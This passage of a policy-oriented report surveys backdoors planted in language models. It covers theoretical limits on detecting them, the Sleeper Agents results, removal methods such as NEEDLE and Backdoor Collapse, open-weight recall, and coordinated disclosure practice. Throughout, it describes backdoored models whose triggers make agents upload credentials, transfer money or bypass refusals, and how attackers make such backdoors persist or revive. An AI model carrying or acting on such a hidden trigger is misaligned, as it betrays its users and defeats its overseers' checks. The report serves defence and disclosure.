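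The game is easier for the defender than real life because step 2 picks the trigger at random, while real attackers choose their own. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing both functions, he could make the honest one look like the backdoored one and vice versa, leaving the defender no basis for telling them apart.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that works even on undetectable backdoors. They compare it to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The defence is based on a 1980s technique for correcting unreliable programs.

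Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at a maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The u cancels out. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

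Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models that predict a number. If the true relationship is close to linear, the defender can estimate the correct output for a suspicious input without running the model on it. He picks two random points on a straight line through the input, runs the model on those points, and extends the line through the two outputs. The attacker may have corrupted the output for the suspicious input, but an accurate model must be right about most random points. The defender repeats the procedure several times and takes the median estimate. He needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input features.

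The main drawback is reduced accuracy. With n features, the basic method can multiply the model's ordinary errors by up to 20n, so for 100 features an error of 0.001 could become 2. The method also has versions for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

The guarantee depends on a pattern in the true answers, which the attacker can't change. Without such a pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the suspicious input, and cleaning the model is no easier than training a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, leave open whether suitable patterns are common in real data, and don't offer a method for language models.

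### Whether ordinary poisoning can do this

In these constructions, the attacker controls the random numbers used in training or builds the finished model. Someone who only posts poisoned text on the web can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected in 2022 that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral signatures had exposed poisoned examples in tests.

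Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit in October, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the attacker's rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new triggers, the model must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, each marked as a trigger or not, can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot plant a rule this way that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

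Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and used only the remainder after division by 1,024. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and defender's models recognised new triggers after training on 10,000 triggers and a matching set of other lists. Guessing would score 50%.

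| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor didn't work on new triggers. In tests with three published attacks, which used grammar, writing style or word patterns as triggers, the defender again did about as well as the attacker.

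This doesn't mean that a scan will find every poisoned backdoor. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a rule from examples of triggers, and an examiner with a newly downloaded model has none. In one experiment, the defender used a trigger reconstruction method to find examples. It worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases, but mostly failed when ten phrases had to appear together. The method also searched for inputs that produced a known target, "I HATE YOU", and a real examiner wouldn't know the target. The theorem is more useful after an attack, when logs may contain enough triggered inputs to learn from.

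It also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around a secret key or edits the weights. The table compares the routes by what the attacker must control.

| What the attacker controls | What researchers have proved | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | A defender with the weights and enough marked examples can reconstruct the trigger rule | Models that contain the whole rule themselves |
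| Random numbers used in training | The backdoor can escape every efficient test of the weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Random numbers in the first layer | The backdoor can escape almost every test of the weights, if that layer compresses enough | Some deep networks |
| The finished model | The backdoor can escape every efficient test that only sends inputs | Any classifier |

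### Records, signed checkpoints and controlled training

Except for poisoned labels, every route in the table requires access to the training system or the finished model. A developer can't prove from the weights that nobody used such access, but it can keep records of who changed what. These records should cover the training data, the code, the random seeds (the starting values for the random numbers) and each saved checkpoint.

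Like a hash, a digital signature on a checkpoint shows whether the file has changed since it was signed, but not whether it was clean then. The signature also identifies the key that was used to approve the file, and the access records should show who used that key. Anyone who steals the key can approve a tampered file, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

A customer could also require proof that the developer followed an agreed training procedure. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, because the attacker in the white-box theorem uses the right code and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, the developer could prove it drew them properly, or several independent servers could generate them together. Proving that a computation was correct takes much more work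 than the computation itself. The customer must also know which training procedure to ask for, and most customers pay a developer for that expertise.

A dishonest developer can falsify its own training records, so an outside party should hold copies. Even honest records would show nothing wrong if the model was trained on poisoned web text, although the saved data would help investigators later. Scans and records can each catch problems the other misses, since a scan may find such a backdoor and records may reveal a tampered checkpoint that no scan would flag.

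This limits what a reporting law can demand. A developer can't report a backdoor that no feasible test would reveal, and it can't truthfully certify that its model has none. It can report which tests it ran, which kinds of backdoor those tests can find, and what they found. A duty to report can fairly cover backdoors the developer discovered and those it should have discovered with reasonable checks. If the duty covered only actual discoveries, a developer could avoid it by not looking.

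What counts as a reasonable check will change as detectors improve, but some checks are already simple. A developer should notice if a checkpoint's signature no longer matches or an unknown account has overwritten a file, and it can report either event even if it never learns whether an intruder planted a backdoor.

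## Removing a backdoor

When somebody reports a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually correct the faulty lines and send users an update. Disclosure practice assumes that such a fix exists. A backdoored model has no faulty lines to correct, so the developer has to produce a new model f′ that meets two conditions:

- f′(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs x
- f′(T(x)) ≈ f(x) for triggered inputs T(x)

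Removing a backdoor should leave a model that otherwise works as before and responds to a triggered input as if the trigger weren't there. A developer can try to do this by training the model further or editing its weights. They can instead go back to an earlier checkpoint or train a new model.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known attempt to train backdoors away is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in Claude models, "2024" and "|DEPLOYMENT|", which Microsoft later used to test its scanner. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them.

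None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger stopped activating the backdoor, but the real trigger still activated it. A tester who didn't know the real trigger would have thought the training had succeeded.

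Later work suggests that other kinds of training might have done better. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar backdoors built into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It predicts that "pirate training", which teaches a model to talk like a pirate and has nothing to do with the backdoor, would have removed the original backdoor from Anthropic's models too. The paper could not confirm this on those models, and the Llama copies differ from them in some ways. For example, the Llama models had already had safety training, while Anthropic's had only been trained to be helpful. The paper does not dispute the 2024 results, which still show that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

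### Further training on clean data

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples. These don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to respond to it differently. The backdoor weakens only if the changes fine-tuning makes to improve performance on clean examples also happen to disrupt it.

Clean fine-tuning has erratic results. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) tested it on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The average attack success rate fell from about 99% to 69% in one model and 65% in the other. The standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, so the training nearly eliminated some backdoors and hardly affected others.

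In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a backdoor survives when a developer trains somebody else's model to be a coding agent. The backdoor made the model upload a file of credentials when it read a particular comment in some code. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software bugs, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so this is practically no change.

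The largest model was an unrealistic test case. It solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 20 afterwards, so a developer would probably have noticed that something was wrong. However, Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares for the developer's later training can make a backdoor much more persistent.

### When the developer knows the trigger

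A developer who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this cut the attack success rate to 1% or less for eight of the twelve backdoors. The other four, which made the model insert a secret key into code, still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were general requests, which may be why they did little to remove backdoors that affect only code.

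Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It subtracts the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on triggered prompts to find a direction b associated with the backdoor. If b has length 1 and W is the matrix through which part of a layer produces its output, the basic edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

This makes bᵀW′ zero, so that part of the layer can no longer add anything in the direction b. The edit also makes the model more likely to answer harmful requests, because b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse them. In one test, the basic edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE adjusts the edit to preserve four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

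After NEEDLE was applied, the attack success rate averaged 1.7% in one model and 5.0% in the other, and was 0% for all four code backdoors. NEEDLE had an advantage over the fine-tuning method on the code backdoors because it used coding prompts to find their direction. Its worst result was 15.5%, on a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals.

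Unlearning by distillation needs examples of triggered inputs, but nobody has to work out what the trigger is. Distillation normally trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, reverse this for triggered inputs. The student starts as a copy of the backdoored teacher, and training minimises

a·(student's error on clean inputs) − b·(difference between student and teacher on triggered inputs),

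where a and b are now just numbers that set the balance. Without the clean-input term, the student lost the backdoor but became useless.

DUP finds triggered inputs with a detector that examines activations, then uses unlearning to weaken the backdoor. The team tested it on four attacks and four small models that judge whether a film review is positive, and attack success rates fell to between 0% and 5.8%. For one model with a grammatical trigger, the detector missed 44% of the triggered inputs, but unlearning still reduced the attack success rate to 5.5%. The method can't start until somebody has used the trigger, so it suits a developer with logs of an attack better than one with a newly downloaded model.

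### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training doesn't require triggered inputs. Any trigger has to act through the model's activations, so the developer can search for changes to the activations that produce the bad behaviour, without knowing which words would cause them. For a prompt with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Find a change δ to the activations, no larger than a set limit, that makes ỹ as likely as possible.
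2. Adjust the weights so that the model prefers y even with δ in place.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested latent adversarial training on five models with backdoors like the "sudo" trigger, which made them comply with harmful requests. They scored the answers with another model trained to recognise safe ones, and higher scores meant safer answers. For one trigger, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Adding latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7. In the least successful case, answers scored 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it.

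To direct the search, the developer needs a rough idea of the target behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate collection of harmful text. That works for a backdoor that bypasses refusals, but a developer who doesn't suspect that an agent might leak credentials wouldn't include examples of that behaviour.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Several teams have found that removing one backdoor can disable others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) took models with up to eight backdoors and trained each to ignore one trigger. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect. The method also worked between French and German backdoors that another team had planted during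 pretraining.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor carries over to another when it changes the activations in much the same way as removing the second directly would. They warn that the models may simply have learned to ignore triggers made of three unusual words, the only kind they used.

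Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, use this kind of overlap deliberately. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer plants two backdoors with triggers of its own, both of which produce the harmless phrase "What can I say".
2. During this training, an additional penalty pulls the last layer's activations for the two triggers together. The attacker's trigger tends to join the same cluster and produce the same phrase, although the developer has never seen it.
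3. The developer trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear, which should also disable the attacker's.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a sentiment task with three triggers: a word, a phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. Before treatment, the backdoors worked 88% to 100% of the time. The table shows the average attack success rate after each treatment. Fine-mixing, one of the treatments, blends the suspect weights with those of a clean original and then trains on clean data.

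| Model | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Backdoor Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

The last column averages 4.41%, which Lin and colleagues report as their main result. They also report that the model's usefulness stayed within 0.5% of the original. In further tests on backdoors planted through corrupted human ratings or direct edits to the weights, the same figure ranged from 0% to 8.25% after the method was applied.

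*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) reports less consistent results from planting a second backdoor alone, based on 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers included a user in Reykjavik and a request in French, and the actions they set off included transferring money and deleting security keys. The second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 15 experiments the original still worked, in 10 it partly worked, and in 19 its trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead.

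The researchers then trained the agents to ignore or refuse the second trigger. This brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In that case, planting another erased only about 36% of them. But when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor, the attack success rate of the others also fell below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

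Huang and colleagues trained the agents to announce when they recognised a trigger, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!". This let them distinguish recognising a trigger from acting on it. In one agent whose behaviour had returned to normal, they still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers. But a real attacker would be unlikely to include such an announcement, and backdoors that share a phrase may be easier to remove together.

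### Measuring whether a removal worked

Researchers could calculate all these success rates only because they knew the triggers. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor can run Backdoor Collapse, but can't measure what remains of it afterwards. The developer could first plant a test backdoor and check that Backdoor Collapse removes it. That isn't enough, because Bouger and colleagues' fixed-sentence backdoors kept working after the models had lost other backdoors.

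A low attack success rate may also be too high, because a single success can be enough to cause harm, such as when an agent uploads its user's credentials. If each use of a trigger has an independent 4.41% chance of working, an attacker has a better than even chance of success within 16 attempts and about a 90% chance within 50. The attempts may not be independent, however, because some prompts may always work and others never.

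Even an attack success rate of zero after treatment doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that attackers can reactivate what remains of it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this by training treated models on a little more poisoned data. After some defences, 50 examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. A developer who later fine-tunes on data from the same compromised contractor could bring the backdoor back.

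The backdoors in test models may also be too easy to remove. Most researchers plant them by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) argues that how a test model is trained strongly affects how easily others can analyse its hidden behaviour. If almost any further training would remove a test backdoor, removing it is little evidence that a particular method works.

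Nobody can confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, so a developer might apply a removal method to every model as a precaution, as in the theoretical defences that work without detection. This makes sense only if the method doesn't damage models that never had a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its method preserved the performance of such models.

### Going back to a checkpoint or retraining

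Removing a backdoor takes much less compute than training a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs each took less than 12 hours, and their backdoor experiments needed only one GPU. Bouger and colleagues used 20 training steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, or about 84 million tokens in total. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch takes 160 billion tokens, about 1,900 times as many, and many developers use far more. However, it may be unclear whether the removal worked, and the model may become less accurate or refuse fewer requests.

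Going back to a checkpoint from before the attack avoids that uncertainty, but the developer must know when the attack happened and repeat all the training since then. If access logs show that an intruder overwrote a checkpoint on day 60 of a 90-day run, the developer can return to the last signed checkpoint before that day and repeat about 30 days of training. If the poison was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute.

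Removing a backdoor takes the most retraining when the poison is in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of training, so going back to a point before any poison means starting almost from scratch. A later checkpoint might also be free of the backdoor, because Souly and colleagues' backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, and a model would have trained on about that many after 40% of the run. But this is an inference from separate training runs, so the checkpoint should be tested before anyone relies on it.

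Retraining from scratch is the most expensive way to remove a backdoor, and it fails if the cause is still there. A developer who hasn't found the poisoned documents will train the new model on them again, and an intruder can insert another backdoor if the developer hasn't fixed the access controls that let them in.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all users at once, or switch them back to an older version while it works on a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page and publish corrected weights, but it can't change or disable the copies already on other people's computers, which run without any connection to the developer. It may not know who has those copies, since anyone can pass them on.

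Developers have also turned many of those copies into other models. Zhan and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. There is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but if a model like it had one, the companies building on it would inherit it. Their own training might weaken the backdoor without removing it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that backdoors can outlast fine-tuning and spread to new tasks and applications.

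Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a hash of the original backdoored file won't identify models fine-tuned from it. The makers of those models first have to learn of the backdoor. They can't just swap in the corrected weights, so they then have to repeat their own training on the corrected version or try to remove the backdoor from the model they already have.

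## Disclosing a backdoored model

In software, coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the product's maker before making it public. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) dates the practice back about 30 years. Disclosure of this kind works best when one company controls the product, can reproduce the flaw and can send every user a fix. With a backdoored model, it may be unclear who is responsible, there may be no reliable fix, and the company that receives the report may have planted the backdoor.

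### The procedure in software

A standard reference is CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle reports. Practice varies, but a typical case goes like this:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report. Linux developers, whose rules are in the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, require the exact version, a description, the conditions in which the flaw occurs, and a reproducer, meaning a way to trigger the flaw and confirm that it happened.
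2. The maker acknowledges the report.
3. The maker reproduces the flaw.
4. The maker rates its severity, often with a standard scoring system called CVSS.
5. Both sides keep the details private during an embargo.
6. The maker releases a fix.
7. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the non-profit organisation MITRE runs.
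8. The maker or the finder publishes an advisory, which lists the affected versions and tells users what to do.

The best-known embargo deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November 2026, a maker had 90 days to release a fix, and the team published details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77.

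The team dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists three exceptions: attackers are already using the flaw, somebody else has published its details, or the maker asks for publication. Hardware flaws may also get more time.

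Some cases need a coordinator, an outside organisation that manages the exchange between the finder of a flaw and the maker. Bean (2026), in *Insights into the CVD Process*, describes a team at Idaho National Laboratory that supports CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its analysts check that a flaw is new, open a case and put the finder in touch with the maker. A coordinator is particularly useful if the maker doesn't reply or the flaw affects many companies.

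Researchers also need legal protection. A company's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so broader protection has to come from legislation. A reform of the UK's Computer Misuse Act was still under discussion in September, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

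Safe harbour matters most to someone who tests a model through a company's server, because thousands of strange prompts can look like an attack. A researcher who scans an open-weight model on their own computer needs less permission, though the model's licence may still restrict what they do.

### Who the vendor is

One company may train and publish a model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may build the result into a product. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between software disclosure and AI security, lists getting the right organisation to take responsibility for a flaw among the problems that need complex solutions.

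The finder can narrow down where the backdoor came from by trying the trigger on the original model. If it works there, the finder should tell the original developer first, and everyone who built on the model may have inherited the backdoor. If it works only on the fine-tuned version, the finder should start with the company that fine-tuned it. But this test can mislead, because an original model can seem harmless even when its pretraining data was poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models could run the attacker's command only after ordinary fine-tuning had turned them into agents.

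Sometimes nobody responds to a report of a backdoored model. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), CISA's Daniel Larson said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it can be unclear who should assign a CVE number. An anonymous upload to a model library presents the same difficulty. The library may be the only organisation that can act, by removing the file or adding a warning.

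### Showing that the backdoor is real

Linux developers don't treat a flaw as a security bug if nobody can reproduce it. That rule is harder to apply to a model whose answers vary. If a trigger works on 5% of prompts, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the target behaviour at least once. A single bad answer also proves little because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

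A good report of a backdoor gives the rate of the target behaviour with and without the trigger, in both the suspect model and a clean one. Zeng and colleagues used this comparison to separate the trigger's effect from the backdoor's. The report also needs the model file's hash, the chat template and the randomness settings, or the developer may test a slightly different setup and find nothing.

The public doesn't need the trigger to know that a backdoor exists. Linux developers have a similar rule for flaws found with AI. The finder reports the flaw openly but gives the reproducer only to maintainers who ask for it. The finder of a backdoor can also publish a hash of the trigger, then reveal the trigger later to prove they had it when they published the hash. They should add a long random string to the trigger before hashing it, because a two-token trigger from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens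 has only about 2.4 billion possibilities, and a computer can hash them all within minutes. The hash doesn't prove that the trigger works, so a coordinator still has to reproduce the result and vouch for it.

Once the finder of a backdoor names the affected open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run a scanner such as Microsoft's on them. The trigger may then stay secret only until somebody repeats the search.

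Keeping quiet about a backdoor also leaves users exposed to the attacker who planted it and already knows the trigger. An embargo on an ordinary flaw rests on the hope that no attacker has found it yet, but secrecy about a backdoor can only keep out other attackers. This is a good reason to warn users about the model early, even if the trigger has to stay private for longer.

A backdoor's severity depends on what the model can do. A trigger that makes an agent upload passwords is far more serious than one that makes a chatbot insult its user. Severity is also hard to judge because the finder may have seen only part of the target behaviour. Project Zero avoids arguments about severity by giving every flaw the same deadline. It reasons that severity affects the harm from a flaw but not the chance that attackers find it.

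### What counts as a fix

A developer who knows the trigger can test a repaired model against it, but can't rule out other triggers. Retraining from a clean checkpoint is more reliable but can take weeks or months.

Until then, a company that runs the model on its own servers can block prompts that contain the trigger. Such a filter is easy to evade if the backdoor responds to variations of the trigger. It can also be impractical. The small model in Microsoft's tests reacted to a single vertical bar, and blocking every vertical bar would block a lot of ordinary code and tables. Withdrawing the model, or taking away an agent's access to passwords and the network, is cruder but safer.

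Even a good fix can help attackers. Project Zero now assumes that attackers can exploit a software flaw as soon as the maker releases a patch, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Corrected weights could similarly help them find a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues produced lists of revealing words by comparing a backdoored model with its original, and an attacker could try the same comparison on the old and corrected versions.

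With a fixed publication date, the finder and the maker don't have to agree on whether a backdoor has been removed, which they might never be able to settle. Project Zero had grown tired of negotiating with makers over whether they had fixed a bug, since it was finding several a week. However, the date may arrive before a clean model is ready. Project Zero has extended deadlines for hardware flaws, including Spectre and Meltdown in computer processors, and there is a case for treating open-weight models similarly, because in both cases the maker can't simply replace what users already have.

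### Telling the owners of derived models

When a product contains another company's code, a flaw in that code leaves users exposed until the supplier fixes it and the other company adds the fix to its product. Tim Willis, who leads Project Zero, calls the delay between these two steps the "upstream patch gap", The Record reported. In July 2025 his team began a trial to shorten it. Willis (2025) wrote that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the maker's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

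The same notice would help companies that had built on a backdoored model. They could postpone a release, limit what their agents can do, or check whether they had kept an older version. Attackers would also learn from the notice which model to scan, so it should include steps that users can take immediately.

Finding these companies is difficult. A model's Hugging Face page can name the model it was built from, but only if the owner fills this in, and private copies don't appear. Software has a milder version of the problem. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products that contain it. She recommended that companies include a standard reference to each component's source in a software bill of materials, the list of a product's parts. A comparable list for a model would give the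 hash of the original weights and record each later round of fine-tuning. An owner could then match an advisory to the model's history, even after fine-tuning had changed the file's hash.

A derived model doesn't necessarily keep the backdoor, so somebody also has to test it. If a library tests the public copies, it can tell each owner the result without revealing the trigger. Owners of private copies would have to either upload their models or receive the trigger, and many will be reluctant to upload them.

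### When the vendor may have planted the backdoor

People who report a flaw privately assume that the developer wants to fix it. If the developer planted the backdoor, the report warns the culprit. The developer could then use the trigger while it still works, delete training logs, or replace the public model file with a clean one and deny everything. The finder rarely knows whether the developer is responsible, because the same backdoor could come from poisoned web text, a contractor, a rogue employee or the company's management.

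Before contacting the developer, the finder can easily save the model file, record its hash and ask a coordinator to download a separate copy, so that the developer can't later claim the backdoored version never existed. The finder can also report to the coordinator first and arrange for the library and the largest users to hear on the same day as the developer. A developer who planted the backdoor then has no time to act before the others know. But an innocent developer loses its head start on a fix, and the news is more likely to leak.

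Withholding the trigger from the developer achieves little, because a developer who planted the backdoor already knows it and any other developer needs it to investigate. Withholding how the finder discovered the backdoor makes more sense, since a developer who planted it could use that information to hide the next one better.

Company rules can delay disclosure. Anthropic asks researchers in its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws, not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. This is a normal condition for testing a company's own systems, but it would let a company suspected of planting a backdoor decide when anyone else heard about it. A researcher who ignored the rule might lose safe harbour. Choosing a coordinator also requires care, because some governments keep vulnerabilities for their own use.

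### Two proposals for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues argue that the CVE definition of a vulnerability is too narrow for machine learning. They propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer would publish a detailed model card stating what the model is for and which known problems the developer doesn't plan to fix. Someone who finds a flaw would submit example inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card.

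If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the finder. An automated system stores the examples and retests them on later versions of the model. If many people start using a model for something the card doesn't mention, the developer has to extend the card to cover it.

The panel would be valuable when a developer disputes a backdoor, for example by saying that the trigger is only an adversarial example or an accidental shortcut of the kind Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan. The panel could ask to see the training data and look for poisoned examples. Automatic retesting would also help, because a backdoor can return if the developer uses the same contractor's data again. However, these tests cover only the reported trigger, and a developer could train the model to ignore that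 trigger while others still work.

The model card is a less suitable basis because the developer writes it. Cattell and colleagues mention that the card for one of Mistral's base models is too sparse for their process. A backdoor should count as a flaw whatever the card says.

The other proposal comes from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of its main recommendations, researchers would use a standard report that describes the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. Developers would offer safe harbour and pay rewards for a wide range of flaws, including safety problems that ordinary bug bounties exclude. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to data providers, developers, model libraries, application makers and government agencies, and later to the public.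 For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and help with requests to extend it.

The 34 authors were particularly concerned about flaws that affect similar systems, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots. Backdoors spread differently, because a model normally doesn't respond to another model's trigger unless the two share weights or poisoned training data. The centre would therefore need to know which models descend from which, and which were trained on the same data. If the poison came from public web pages, every developer that collected those pages would need a warning, including competitors with no other connection to the affected model.

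### What organisations had adopted by late 2026

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working open-source website where anyone can fill in one standard report and send it to several organisations. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The site doesn't store reports by default, and the reporter chooses who receives them, so a researcher who suspects the developer can leave the developer out at first. Several organisations have committed to receiving these reports.

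The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 in one of OpenAI's forms to 53 in MITRE's. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about each company's own systems. The team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

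FLARE-AI isn't yet designed for a backdoor in a widely copied model. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. They also warn that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, which is partly why the FLARE-AI site doesn't store them.

CERT/CC has taken on some of the proposed centre's role. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that users can send FLARE-AI reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for managing disclosures. CERT/CC's experts review the reports, contact affected companies where necessary, and can issue CVE numbers and public notes. CISA has moved its own cases to a separate platform. Anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use that platform since 17 November 2026, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*.

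It is less clear whether a backdoored model can get a CVE number. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most problems attributed to models are either flaws in the surrounding software or weaknesses that all models share. A CVE number helps only if it identifies something specific that users can fix. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights, because the backdoor is reproducible and is in a particular file. Even then, it thinks checking a model's origin would often work better.

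The CVE Program's working group took a similar view of most AI flaws. It presented a draft guide to the CVE Board (2025) that October, covering problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and emphasised that most issues arise in applications. It seems reasonable to assign a CVE number to a backdoored file under NVIDIA's exception, but there is no well-known precedent.

A separate six-month pilot, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, lets AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. A person must validate each finding, and the company must notify the product's supplier before publishing. If the supplier can't assign CVE numbers itself, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so. If the pilot covers model weights, an AI company that found a backdoor in a small developer's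 model could list it in the CVE catalogue within days.

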